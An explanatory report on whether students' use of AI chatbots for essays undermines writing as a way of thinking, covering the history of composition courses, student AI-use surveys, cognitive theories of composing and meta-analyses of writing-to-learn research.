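# Academic writing instruction after ChatGPT: does AI use undermine writing as a way of thinking?

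## What do college writing courses teach, and what did ChatGPT change?

First-year composition is the writing course that most US colleges require of new students. It usually lasts one or two semesters, isn't tied to a particular subject, and consists largely of writing and revising essays. Many colleges also require writing-intensive courses, which teach a subject such as history or biology and include a set amount of graded writing. Teachers defend both kinds of course partly by arguing that writing a text gives the writer new understanding. If this writing-as-thinking argument is right, students who have someone else write their text miss out on that understanding. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, students have been able to have software write the text in seconds, for little or no money.

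### The required course

Freshman composition is a peculiarly American course. Fleming (2011), in *Freshman Composition in the United States, 1885–Present*, traces it to Harvard in the 1870s and 1880s. There, a year of instruction in written English, with a short essay or "theme" due every week, replaced a mostly oral training in rhetoric. Harvard had added an English composition to its entrance exam in 1874, and half the applicants failed it. By 1900 almost every college in the country taught the course, and a century later it accounted for more credit hours than any other.

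Colleges have mostly given the job of reading student themes to junior and temporary staff. According to *Freshman English and Theme-Correcting in Harvard College*, a turn-of-the-century account, eleven instructors handled 620 or 630 students, or about 57 each, who wrote daily themes as well as longer fortnightly ones. Kahn's *Anyone Can Teach Writing* cites a 2013 finding that adjuncts, meaning faculty without a tenure-track post, taught more than 70 percent of general education writing courses. At the University of Connecticut's main campus, most of the instructors are graduate teaching assistants, mostly from the English department, according to UConn's *Instructors* page.

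There is no standard first-year writing course. A census of writing programs at 900 colleges in 2013 and 2014 found that 58 percent housed first-year writing outside the official writing program or department, usually in English, according to Inside Higher Ed. Some colleges have replaced composition with a seminar that faculty from any department can teach. This change is common enough that the National Census of Writing lists it as an answer on its questionnaire.

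The nearest thing to a shared syllabus for college writing courses is the *WPA Statement on the Five Knowledge Domains of First-Year Composition* (2026), from the Council of Writing Program Administrators, the professional body for people who run these courses. The domains are rhetorical knowledge (fitting a text to its readers and purpose), conventions and language, critical reading and thinking, material conditions and technologies, and composing processes. The hope is that students will carry what they learn into other courses and jobs. The statement places generative AI outside these domains, as a "cross-category" topic, because the field still disputes "to what extent writing programs should teach GenAI, if at all."

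### From finished themes to drafts

For most of the history of college writing courses, teachers graded finished texts. Villanueva and Arola (2011) write in *Cross-talk in comp theory* that students usually read a model text, discussed how it worked, and then wrote something that followed its pattern. The teacher, who was trained in literary criticism, judged how closely they had followed it. Nobody paid much attention to how writers produced a text.

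That changed from the 1960s on, with what writing teachers call the process movement. A 1963 survey of existing research called for studies of writing itself. In 1966 about fifty English teachers from Britain and the United States met at Dartmouth College, where the Americans learned that their British colleagues taught writing as a means of personal development and self-discovery. The movement's best-known manifesto is a short 1972 talk by the journalist Donald Murray, which Villanueva and Arola reprint. Murray told teachers to stop performing autopsies on student papers and to teach "the process of discovery through language." He divided writing into three stages and estimated that prewriting (research, daydreaming, notes, outlines) takes about 85 percent of a writer's time, the first draft as little as 1 percent, and rewriting perhaps 14 percent. He offered no data, and the figures are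 best taken as a working writer's guess. He advised that students pick their own subjects and write as many drafts as they need, that teachers leave the drafts ungraded, and that grammar and spelling come last.

Janet Emig's 1977 essay "Writing as a Mode of Learning" gave the movement its theory, and within a few decades the practice was routine. An earlier CWPA statement called for students to take a project through multiple drafts. The University of Maine System's *Outcomes for First Year Composition in the UMS Writing Programs* include a line much like Murray's: students will "compose as a means to discover and reconsider ideas."

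This helps explain why the take-home essay became the main assignment. A fifty-minute class is too short for several drafts, or for what Murray called time to "stare out windows." Essays written at home take up no class time, and one overworked instructor can read them in the evening. In Britain, where exams had a larger role, many universities switched to 24-hour take-home papers because of the pandemic, and some never switched back. Take-home assignments depend on students writing the essays they submit. Students could always copy or pay a ghostwriter, but copying was easy to trace and ghostwriters cost money. Contractor and Reyes (2025) write in *Generative AI in Higher Education* that AI now produces essays instantly and at near-zero marginal cost.

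The college writing course was insecure long before ChatGPT. Fleming documents more than a century of complaints that the course is drudgery to teach and does not work, along with deep doubts among composition scholars that anyone can teach eighteen-year-olds to write in a semester or two. In 1969 the English department at the University of Wisconsin voted 27 to 8 to drop the second semester of its course, and the university did not have a real writing requirement again until the 1990s.

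### What a chatbot does with an essay prompt

ChatGPT and its competitors Claude and Gemini each run on a large language model, a program that computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of writing, then train it further to give useful answers to instructions. If a student asks for 1,500 words on whether Antigone was right to defy Creon, the model generates the essay one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the request and everything generated so far. The same request made twice gives two different essays, so plagiarism software that searches for copied passages finds little.

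The early results were often poor. Anson and Cole (2026), in *Empirical Studies of Writing and Generative AI*, recall badly assembled information, invented references and styles that did not suit the genre. They also recall that the tools improved so fast that researchers worried their findings would be outdated before publication. In late 2026 a student can upload the assignment sheet, the readings and the grading criteria and get back a competent essay with real sources. The same tools can search for further reading, imitate the style of the student's earlier papers, and revise in response to an instructor's comments. They can also produce notes, an outline and a convincingly rough first draft, so collecting drafts is a weaker safeguard against AI-written work than it once was. The tools still make mistakes, and a student who has not done the reading will find them hard to catch.

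*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that about 42 percent of UK undergraduates thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. In the arts and humanities, which set the most essays, only 25 percent thought so.

### How many students use it, and for what

Stephenson and Armstrong polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. Kortext, which sells AI study tools, sponsored the survey. Ninety-four percent of the students had used generative AI in some way to prepare assessed work, up from 89 percent a year earlier and just over half the year before that. (Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, gave nearly the same figures for the two earlier years, 88 and 53 percent.) The jump from about half coincided with a change of polling company,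 and the latest questionnaire added options, such as using AI to search the internet, that make it easier to count as a user. But the trend is far too steep for either change to fully account for it.

The 94 percent total counts a student who asked for a definition together with one who submitted a chatbot's essay, so we can learn little about writing from it. This report distinguishes delegation, in which AI writes all or most of the text, from tutoring use, in which the student does the writing and asks AI to explain, question or comment. Contractor and Reyes draw much the same distinction between automating and augmenting, and they found that augmenting was more common at the selective US college they surveyed.

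The most recent US figures support the same conclusion. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed Dartmouth students and, in September 2026, a separate national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges. Dartmouth (2026) published the main national results, and Whitford (2026) reported others in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*. The British and American questions are worded differently, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

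| What students say they use AI for | UK: Stephenson and Armstrong | US: Dartmouth and Whitford |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 61% |
| Summarising articles or readings | 49% | 39% |
| Structuring thoughts (UK) or making outlines (US) | 39% | 35% |
| Generating text and then editing it (UK) or drafting essays (US) | 25% | 23% |
| Putting AI text into the work directly (UK) or with little editing (US) | 12% | 8% |

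Asking AI for explanations is clearly tutoring use and the last two rows are delegation, but the rows in between are harder to classify. Murray counts outlining as part of the 85 percent of writing that happens before the first draft, so a student who asks AI for a structure and then writes every sentence may still have left much of the thinking to AI. Inserting AI text directly is still the least common use, but in Britain it has grown from 3 percent to 8 and then 12 percent in two years.

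These figures are self-reported, and students have reasons to under-report. Only 8 percent of the US sample admitted to pasting in AI text with little editing, while 50 percent said their peers did it. For drafting essays, the figures were 23 and 54 percent. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon accept that some students are hiding their own cheating, but they also suggest that students overestimate how often others cheat, or report the worst thing they have seen anyone do. Twenty classmates may all know about the same student who pastes. But the two figures nearly match for explaining concepts (61 percent for oneself, 58 for peers), and since the gap appears mainly for embarrassing uses, it looks like under-reporting. The true figure for pasting is probably above 8 percent, but the survey cannot show by how much.

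Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) gives a higher estimate. In October 2025, 36 percent of about 3,800 US students said they used AI daily or weekly for writing papers, while 64 percent said they used it that often for help with coursework they did not understand. The sample included students at two-year colleges, and "writing papers" could cover anything from fixing a paragraph to having AI write the whole essay.

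Chat logs and student papers show how students use AI more directly than questionnaires do. Anson and Cole summarise a study by Madsen-Hardy of six pilot sections of a writing course at a US university, where students could use AI for up to half of a paper's text if they marked it in blue. Half of the 50 students included no AI text. Of those who did, 93 percent used no complete AI paragraph and worked smaller pieces into their own prose. These students may have been unusual, and they knew that someone would look at their AI use. In another study that Anson and Cole describe, Sørhaug read 108 conversations between Norwegian school pupils and educational chatbots. Pupils who asked for advice on structure got ready-made sentences, and pupils who asked for feedback got finished revisions. So a student who asks a chatbot for tutoring can end up delegating the writing without meaning to.

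### How to read the experiments

Surveys cannot show what AI does to students, because those who delegate their essays may already be weaker writers, busier, or less interested in the course, and would then do worse on a later test even if AI had no effect. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning who gets AI. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap larger than chance would produce is the effect of AI.

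What researchers measure matters just as much. If students write better essays with a chatbot, that shows only that the chatbot is useful. To find out what students have learned, researchers need an unaided test, meaning a test or essay done without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates in supervised sessions learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay, after being randomly assigned to work with or without access to ordinary AI tools. All then took unaided tests, immediately and a week later. The delay matters because students forget some of what they learned within days.

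Studies use different tests and grading scales, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. To calculate an effect, they subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the SD. If essay grades have an SD of 10 points, a 3-point gain is 0.3 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. A gain of 0.1 SD would move that student to about the 54th.

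Small studies need particular caution. Two groups of 30 students who get identical treatment will differ by 0.3 standard deviations or more about a quarter of the time by chance. To reliably detect a true effect of that size, a study needs about 175 students in each group.

### Cheating, learning and thinking

People who argue about AI and student writing often treat these three as one subject. Whether a given use is cheating depends on the course's rules and on what the student discloses. Madsen-Hardy's students broke no rule when they put AI-generated sentences in blue, but the same sentences could bring a misconduct charge in a course that bans AI.

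Whether students learn when they use AI does not depend on whether the rules allow it. A student who breaks a ban by having AI explain a hard reading has cheated but may understand the reading better, while a student who is free to delegate work to AI may learn nothing. Armesto (2026), in *'Question of our time'*, reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee concluded in the summer of 2026 that the chief worry about AI is that it can "deprive students of the opportunity to learn." That worry would apply even if all professors allowed every use of AI.

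Thinking is the hardest of the three to test. A student might do well on an unaided quiz about *Antigone* even after taking the essay's thesis from a chatbot, considering fewer objections to it, and never discovering in a second draft that the first idea was wrong. To detect this, researchers have to both observe students as they write and examine their finished arguments.

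## What does it mean to say that writing is a way of thinking?

Teachers often say that "writing is thinking," but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean that people find out what they think while they write. Others mean that years of writing make people better at thinking in general. *Teaching students the connection between writing and thinking*, a University Affairs column for Canadian instructors, makes both claims. The writing-as-thinking argument is only about what a writer comes to understand by composing a particular text, and Janet Emig's essay is still the best-known case for it.

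### Emig's case

In *Writing as a Mode of Learning*, Emig (1977) claimed that writing is "not merely valuable, not merely special, but unique" as a way to learn. Psychologists broadly agreed that successful learning is active, connects ideas, gives learners feedback, and moves at their own pace. Emig supported her claim by matching these features to corresponding features of writing.

Most writing is slower than most talking, and the writer sets the speed. Emig quotes Jean-Paul Sartre, who gave up writing when he lost the sight in his second eye and refused to switch to a tape recorder. He said that a reader can linger over a sentence, but a tape runs at the machine's speed, so he would always lag behind it or run ahead. Emig also draws on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who claimed that slowness helps by giving the writer time to take ideas apart, recombine them, and go back to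 an earlier stage of the thought.

Writers can go back because writing leaves a visible record. A writer can reread a paragraph seconds after finishing it and see, without a teacher's help, that it does not follow from the one before. Notes and early drafts also show how the idea developed. Ideas that came one after another become what Luria calls a "simultaneous, self-reviewing structure", which the writer can look over all at once.

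Emig's third point, about connections, comes from another Soviet psychologist, Lev Vygotsky. When people talk silently to themselves, they leave most things out because they already know what they are talking about. Someone thinking about *Antigone* might think only "but the brother". To write that thought down for an absent reader, they have to explain what they mean about the brother and whether it supports or undermines the previous point. Vygotsky called this the "deliberate structuring of the web of meaning." Speakers do some of this too, but they can rely on the setting and on seeing when a listener is puzzled.

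Emig also drew on the work of the American psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people learn by doing, through images and through words. She argued that writers do all three nearly at once, since the hand turns words into something the eye can see. This is one of her weaker points, because drawing and labelling a diagram combines all three just as well.

Emig's case that writing is unique has gaps too. She argued that of the four uses of language (listening, talking, reading and writing), only writing both originates a text and leaves a record of it. Talk, she wrote, leaves a record only by "the circuitous routing of a transcribed tape," but a phone can now transcribe speech as someone talks. She said that a full case would also compare writing with composing a film, a painting or an equation, but she skipped those comparisons because few students get to try such things. She also valued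 talk, and thought a silent classroom "anathema to learning."

The essay's claims about the brain have aged worst, though the rest of its argument does not depend on them. Emig wrote that writing requires "the fullest possible functioning of the brain" because it uses both hemispheres, with the right one supplying emotion, intuition and images. Her evidence included a *New York Times* article, a book about brain-damaged patients, and William Faulkner's remark that *The Sound and the Fury* began with a picture of a little girl's muddy drawers. Neuroscientists have since abandoned the simple contrast between a logical left brain and an intuitive right one. Most complex activities also use both hemispheres, so using both would not set writing apart.

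Lunsford, who later directed Stanford's writing program, recalls in *Writing—and Learning* that she read Emig's essay straight through twice in 1977. She still thinks Emig "nailed" the connection between writing and learning, though she has gone back several times to rethink what the essay says about speaking and listening.

The match between the two lists is a reason to expect an effect, but Emig had almost no evidence of one. The slowness of writing might help a writer think, or it might make the writer lose track of an idea. Emig seems to have known this, since she called her essay "at once over-elaborate and under specific" and ended by asking for research, experimental as well as speculative, on what learners lose by not writing. She warned that without such research, writing as a central academic activity "may not long endure."

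### Where the new ideas might come from

Emig described features of writing but did not explain how a writer gets from one idea to the next. Linda Flower and John Hayes, who had writers think aloud as they worked, proposed an explanation in a 1981 paper. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces the idea of writing as thinking partly to that paper. Flower and Hayes divided writing into planning (finding and organising ideas to suit one's goals), translating (putting them into words) and reviewing (reading and changing the result). Writers move between these processes rather than completing them in order. They can revise a sentence before typing it, or see halfway through a paragraph that the plan won't work.

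In this model, new ideas come from the writer's goals. A student who wants to convince a sceptical reader has a harder problem than one who only wants to fill two pages, and may have to change their own position to solve it. In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) summarise research which found that expert writers set themselves more elaborate problems than novices do, and Flower and Hayes thought this was why experts so often describe writing as discovery.

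In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later dropped planning and reviewing as separate parts of the model. In his newer version, writers propose ideas, put them into language, transcribe them and evaluate the results. Making a written plan involves all four activities, so outlining is already part of composing in this model, as it is in Murray's.

Flower and Hayes's account left it unclear how inexperienced writers produce passable essays while doing so little of this problem solving. In 1987, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia proposed an explanation: there are two ways to write. In one, which they called knowledge telling, the writer takes a cue from the assignment, retrieves something from memory, checks that it is on topic and writes it down. The new sentence then serves as the cue for the next one. A writer who knows the topic and what an essay looks like can produce something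 orderly and sensible this way without learning anything from writing it.

In knowledge transforming, the writer works out what is true and, at the same time, what will work in this text for this reader. Work on either problem raises new problems of the other kind. *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) gives the case of a writer who looks for an example of a belief to strengthen an argument. The search leads the writer to revise the belief, and the revised belief changes the essay's purpose.

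The same paper tested the idea on 36 Toronto schoolchildren, in grades 4, 6 and 8, and six adults. Each planned aloud, then wrote, a page on whether children should be able to choose their school subjects. Raters sorted the main points into three levels:

- a bare answer, such as "No, I don't think students should choose";
- a qualified answer, such as "Children in high school should choose, but not in grade school";
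- a distinct idea that the question did not contain, such as "The degree of choice should increase with age."

Older writers took longer and reached more sophisticated points. The researchers also counted six planning moves, including searching for a main point and checking whether all the ideas fit together. Statistically, these moves could account for how sophisticated the main point was. In a second experiment, children picked the better paraphrase of a main point they had written, and the younger ones' choices suggested that they had never intended to make a point. The study included only six adults, and Bereiter and colleagues acknowledge that older and younger writers differ in much besides writing skill. Still, it seems safe to conclude that people can write an essay without doing much thinking. Kruse and Anson (2023) quote a description of writing and thinking as "practically twins",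 with a qualifier that people tend to omit, "at least in mature adults."

David Galbraith, a psychologist at Southampton, thinks both models are incomplete because they assume that a writer's knowledge sits in memory as ready-made ideas, which the writer retrieves and rearranges. He argues that much of what people know is not stored as statements. He compares it to a small artificial neural network that has learned facts about animals. The network contains no sentence about canaries, but given the inputs "canary" and "can," it produces "grow," "move," "fly" and "sing" from the strengths of its connections. A writer likewise produces a sentence on the spot, as the best fit to everything he or she knows about the topic. No single sentence can capture all of that knowledge. Writing a sentence down suppresses the part it has expressed, and what remains shapes the next sentence, which may qualify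 or even contradict the one before.

Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate how writing can be a way of thinking with an invented student who is explaining why a balance beam tips. He writes that the heavier side goes down, then immediately adds that this is true only if the weights are the same distance from the centre. A weight nearer the centre might not tip the beam, he writes, so perhaps both weight and distance matter. He had not put this idea into words before he started writing.

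They also describe a real participant, who was writing about whether dependence on computers and the internet is a good thing. She had listed good and bad effects but had no conclusion. Over several paragraphs she asked herself whether people should ban the internet, decided they shouldn't, remembered an alcohol-industry slogan about drinking in moderation, and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation." She made this her title and deleted the paragraphs that had led to it. The conclusion isn't profound, but she reached it by writing, and a teacher who saw only the finished essay couldn't have known that.

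The most direct evidence for this theory comes from *Discovery Through Writing*, in which Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) logged writers' keystrokes and asked them how well they understood the topic. Before drafting, some writers made an outline and others summed up their view in a single sentence. Reported understanding rose more among writers who reorganised the text as they went. It also rose among those who wrote sentences quickly and then reworked them on the spot, but only if they had started from the single sentence. Writers with outlines gained little. Quick, spontaneous drafting was also associated with worse essays. This fits the theory, since a writer who is still finding out what to say will not say it in the best order.

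These results need some caution because people can feel they understand something without understanding it. The researchers also did not assign anyone to write spontaneously, so the fast drafters may have differed in other ways. Most of the research on this theory comes from Galbraith's own group, and Galbraith and Baaijen concede that ordinary problem solving, done sentence by sentence, might explain the findings just as well. But under either explanation, some of the discovery happens during drafting, and the quality of the finished essay is a poor measure of how much its writer learned.

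### A thesis sentence, revised twice

Suppose a student has to write about whether Antigone was right to defy Creon. In Sophocles's play, King Creon forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, whom he considers a traitor, and she buries him anyway. The student begins with this thesis:

> Antigone was right to defy Creon because the laws of the gods stand above the laws of the state.

He could write this with very little thought. It answers the question and repeats the reason Antigone gives Creon. It is close to a bare answer on the Toronto scale.

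He goes looking for quotations to support it and finds an awkward speech near the end of Antigone's part. She says there that she would not have broken the law to bury a husband or a child, because she could have had another. Her parents are dead, so she can never have another brother. But if the gods require burial, they presumably require it for husbands too. He adjusts the sentence:

> Antigone was right to defy Creon, although she acted out of love for her brother as well as duty to the gods.

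This version adds a new fact but no new thought yet. "Although" marks a difficulty, but he has not worked out what it is.

He finds this out when he tries to write the next paragraph, which has to explain why her motive matters. Does it make her less right? Later in the play the prophet Tiresias tells Creon that the gods are refusing the city's sacrifices because the body lies unburied. So the gods wanted the burial, whatever Antigone's reasons for it. The student has been treating "was the act right?" and "was her reason good?" as one question, and they have different answers. He writes:

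> Antigone was right to bury her brother, but for a reason that would have let her leave a husband unburied.

The new thought was to separate the act from the reason, and it came from trying to justify the word "although." Each theory can explain this. Flower and Hayes would say that reviewing a sentence sent the student back to planning. Bereiter and Scardamalia would say that the need for a good quotation turned into a problem about what was true. Galbraith would say that the second version left something unsaid, and that the student discovered it by trying to write the next sentence.

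If the student gave a chatbot the first version and asked for a stronger thesis, it could return the third in seconds. He might understand it fully, but he would not have found out that his original reason failed, and he might struggle to explain why the thesis mentions a husband. If he instead asked for the strongest objection to his first version, the chatbot or a classmate could direct him to the speech and leave him to work out the consequences.

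### The argument in four premises

"Thinking" is too broad a word to test. *Bridging the gap between writing and cognition* quotes an older complaint, from the study of literacy, that the concepts of literacy and thinking are "too general and too vague" to carry the theories people rest on them. The writing-as-thinking argument is easier to assess as four separate claims:

1. Composing a text makes the writer select, connect and test ideas.
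2. This work gives the writer understanding that he or she did not have before.
3. Other activities do not give that understanding as well.
4. When AI composes the text, it takes this work over from the student.

If all four claims are true, students who have AI compose for them lose understanding that they will not easily get in other ways. All four claims are at least partly empirical.

Whether composing makes people select, connect and test ideas depends on what counts as composing. The claim looks true by definition because nobody would call copying out a page "composing." But if the word covers whatever students do to complete an assigned essay, the claim is not always true. Some students retrieve what they remember, put it in order and stop, which is called knowledge telling. An assignment to summarize the causes of the First World War invites this more than one that asks which cause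 mattered least.

Experiments can test whether the work of writing leads to new understanding, and researchers were running them long before ChatGPT. People who defend the claim often rely on testimony instead. University Affairs cites essayists and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who holds that people who don't write their ideas down "only think" they are thinking. Their experience is probably real. But they are all accomplished writers, and skilled writers are the ones Bereiter and colleagues describe as surprised by what they have written. Writing may not have the same effect on an eighteen-year-old in a required course.

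People tend not to compare writing with other activities, and a fair comparison is hard to make. It would have to set an evening spent on an essay against an evening of discussion, rereading or practice questions. Emig's claim that writing is unique is true only if writing does something that none of these can. The worry about AI requires only that students who delegate their writing don't replace it with something that teaches them as much. If a student delegates an essay on *Antigone* and spends the saved hours arguing about the play with her roommates, she may lose nothing. If she watches television instead, she loses whatever the essay would have taught her, even if a seminar could have taught it equally well.

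How much work AI takes over depends on how students use it. According to University Affairs, students who outsource their writing assignments lose the chance to strengthen their thinking, which is hard to dispute when they paste in an essay. With other uses, *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out, the student may still set the goal, write the prompt and interpret the reply, and a reply may lead the student to reconsider an assumption. That involves selecting and testing ideas, though perhaps less than drafting does. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a split between researchers who find that students leave their analysis to AI and those who find that comparing and questioning its answers supports more complex thinking.

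Even if all four claims held, colleges would still have to decide whether this kind of understanding is worth requiring. History teachers have an obvious reason to care whether students learn any history from writing an essay, while those who teach routine business reports might reasonably accept the loss of understanding.

### People who think by talking

Webb-Davies, in *The Toxic Simplicity of "Writing is Thinking"*, objects that the slogan assumes everyone thinks the way some people do. Webb-Davies has difficulties with executive function and working memory, and ten years ago writing nearly ended their academic path. They had ideas but struggled to start writing, structure the text and find the phrasing that academic readers expect. Dictation and AI-assisted writing now let Webb-Davies develop ideas by speaking, and the essay argues that many multilingual and neurodivergent people are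 in the same position.

The proposed remedy is just to say that writing "can be" thinking. Webb-Davies is more concerned about policy, because teachers who believe the unqualified claim that writing is thinking conclude that any use of AI in a text means there was no thinking behind it, and they end up policing how students write. Yet they already accept translators, editors and speech-to-text software, which also come between a person's ideas and the final wording.

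This seems right as a criticism of the slogan. Webb-Davies's experience is as good evidence as Lamport's, and the view that people differ has some experimental support. Galbraith and Baaijen describe a 1992 experiment by Galbraith that compared people who readily adapt to an audience with people who don't. Those who adapt had more new ideas when they made notes, while the others had few new ideas from notes and many from writing full text.

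Dictation doesn't really contradict the argument that writing is a way of thinking. Hayes's revised model separates transcription, which is mainly spelling and moving the hands, from proposing ideas and putting them into language. People who find transcription hard have less attention left for their ideas. A student who dictates an essay, then reads and revises the transcript, still does all the composing and skips only the typing. She also has the visible record that Emig thought speakers lacked.

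Using AI to phrase ideas is a harder case. Webb-Davies holds that ideas remain the writer's own "even when the language is mediated." That is plausible on Bereiter and Scardamalia's account, provided the student has worked out the points and checks the AI's wording. It is much less plausible on Galbraith's account, in which writers often don't have a finished idea until they try to word it. A student who dictates a muddled explanation and receives a clear one may mistake the software's clarity for her own. Nobody has settled which account is right, or whether the same one is right for everyone.

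For a student who would write nothing without help, any harm from using AI phrasing is small compared with the harm of never finishing. That is a good reason to let such students use AI, but it may still harm students who could have written the sentences themselves.

### Tools as part of thinking

Some philosophers question the more basic assumption that thinking happens in the head and tools merely assist it. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend into the objects a person uses. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who consults a notebook as other people consult their memories. In their view, the notebook can be part of Otto's mind, but only if it meets conditions that *Enacting Media* lists as reliability, trust and easy access.

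Menary (2007), in *Writing as Thinking*, argues that producing and manipulating written sentences is part of thinking, because it lets people complete mental tasks that brain and body could not manage without the page. Doing long division on paper helps in the same way. Overstreet (2022), in *Writing as Extended Mind*, similarly urges writing researchers to see a writer's thinking as spread over time, space and physical tools. But if writers have always thought partly with tools, it is not obvious why a chatbot should be different from a notebook.

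Clark leaves open the possibility that a chatbot could be part of a person's mind. In an interview quoted by Downes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows, and that he expects people to extend their minds with personalised AI. New Scientist reports that he considers handing mental work to such tools neither good nor bad in itself.

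"Properly integrated" is a demanding condition, though. Menary's writer works on the sentences, but a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay does not, and nothing in the theory makes that essay the student's thought. Otto also wrote his own notebook, from things he had learned and accepted, whereas a chatbot's essay on *Antigone* may contain claims that the student has never considered. A student who argues with the chatbot's draft, cuts half of it and rebuilds the rest has a better case for calling the result their own thought. The theory of the extended mind therefore offers little support for delegating an essay to a chatbot, but a good deal for using one as a tutor.

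Unlike notebooks, chatbots can also suggest what to write next. *Generative midtended cognition (2024)* coins the word "midtended," from "intention" and "extension," for cases where generative software contributes while a person's intention is still taking shape. The paper discusses creative atrophy and alienation among the possible risks. If Galbraith is right, the timing matters a great deal, because a suggested sentence replaces the one the writer was about to attempt, and the writer then responds to the suggestion instead of to their own half-formed thought.

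This leaves open what students should be able to do alone. In *Writing As Thinking—By Proxy*, Ippolito (2026) asks which human capabilities AI extends and which it removes, and the same tool could easily do both. Clark himself worries, according to New Scientist, that people who rely on generative AI are vulnerable if a power cut or a cyberattack takes it away. Testing first-year students without AI seems fair, because they are taking the course to acquire an ability they don't yet have. Someone who regards the student and the chatbot as a single thinker might object that this is like confiscating Otto's notebook before asking him for an address, but Otto uses his notebook to make up for an ability he has lost.

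## Did writing help students learn before AI?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers had spent about forty years testing whether writing helps people learn a subject. They call this writing to learn, to distinguish it from learning to write well. A biology teacher who has students explain photosynthesis in writing to a younger child is using writing to learn, and may not correct their spelling. The experiments bear on two of the four claims in the writing-as-thinking argument: that composing gives writers new understanding, and that other activities do not do this as well. There is modest but fairly consistent evidence for the first claim and little for the second.

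### Ackerman's review and the replies

Like Emig, her British contemporary James Britton made his case without experiments. He wanted schools to use more informal, "expressive" writing. As Klein and Boscolo (2016) point out in *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity*, his large study of British classrooms only documented how rarely pupils wrote this way. Britton did not test whether they learned more when they did. Advocates of writing in every subject continued to cite him through the 1980s.

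In 1993 John Ackerman reviewed the existing studies of writing and learning. Klein and Boscolo report that essay writing produced more learning than other activities in only half of these studies, and that journal writing usually had no significant advantage. Ackerman also noticed that people who called writing unique had seldom compared it with other media. He judged the case for writing as a means of learning "at best an argument yet to be made," and thought the research would be easier to understand if people stopped assuming that writing inevitably leads to learning.

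In a 1999 reply, Perry Klein conceded most of this and asked instead which mental processes explain why writing only sometimes leads to learning. He compared four theories, including Britton's and Bereiter and Scardamalia's, and found some, but not conclusive, support for each.

Other researchers answered Ackerman with a better statistical method, meta-analysis, which averages the size of the effect across many studies. Counting how many studies favour writing can mislead, because a small study often misses a real effect.

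### The pooled experiments

*The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) pooled 48 school programs and found a small positive effect on conventional measures of achievement. Effects were larger in programs that ran longer and in programs that used metacognitive prompts, which ask students to reflect on their own understanding, for example by writing about what still confuses them. Effects were smaller in grades 6 to 8 and when the writing assignments were longer.

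Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, used a newer set of studies and strict rules. They accepted only experiments from grades 1 to 12 in which writing was part of the teaching and students took a test beforehand as well as afterwards. They rejected studies that:

- gave the two groups different content or different amounts of teaching time;
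- lost more than 20 percent of their students;
- measured learning by letter grades;
- began with scores so high that students had little room to improve;
- let the comparison group use writing to learn too, unless the other group did more of it.

*Learning through writing*, a review for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, reports on 56 experiments that met the inclusion criteria, with 6,235 students in total. On average, students who wrote (or wrote more) learned 0.30 standard deviations more than the others, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.41. The gain was almost the same in science, social studies and mathematics, and in elementary, middle and high school.

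The rule about teaching time matters most because it meant that students who wrote had to give up something else, such as reading or worksheets. Their gain therefore didn't come just from spending longer on the subject.

One of the 56 experiments followed 73 tenth-graders in four biology classes. All of them wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger students. Two classes then wrote a short newspaper article that developed the same ideas, while the other two did ordinary work such as copying from the board. The two groups had scored the same on a test before the newspaper article. Afterwards, the students who wrote it scored 0.70 SD higher than the others, and eight weeks later they scored 1.09 SD higher. These effects are very large, but with only four classes, a livelier group or a better teacher could explain part of them. Copying from the board is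 also a weak activity to compare writing against.

Clearing House Unterricht also lists the average gains for different kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Number of studies | Average gain (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative writing | 7 | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| Informational writing | 18 | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Journal writing | 18 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| With metacognitive prompts | 30 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.55 |
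| Without metacognitive prompts | 25 | 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| Random assignment | 31 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| No random assignment | 25 | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Open-ended test | 13 | 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice test | 15 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |

Graham and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between kinds of writing, teaching or test, so the differences between rows are weak evidence. Seven studies are too few to conclude that arguing teaches more than explaining. The gap for metacognitive prompts is better supported, because Bangert-Drowns and colleagues had already found it in mostly earlier studies. For the overall effect, 0.21 is a safer estimate than 0.30, because without random assignment, the classes that were given writing may have been ones that would have done better anyway. A gain of 0.21 SD would move a student from the 50th to about the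 58th percentile.

### What an average of 0.30 SD supports

On average, adding writing to lessons helps students learn a little more of the subject, but not every writing assignment helps. In 18 percent of the studies, the students who wrote learned less than those who didn't, The Hechinger Report notes, and Graham and colleagues could not work out why.

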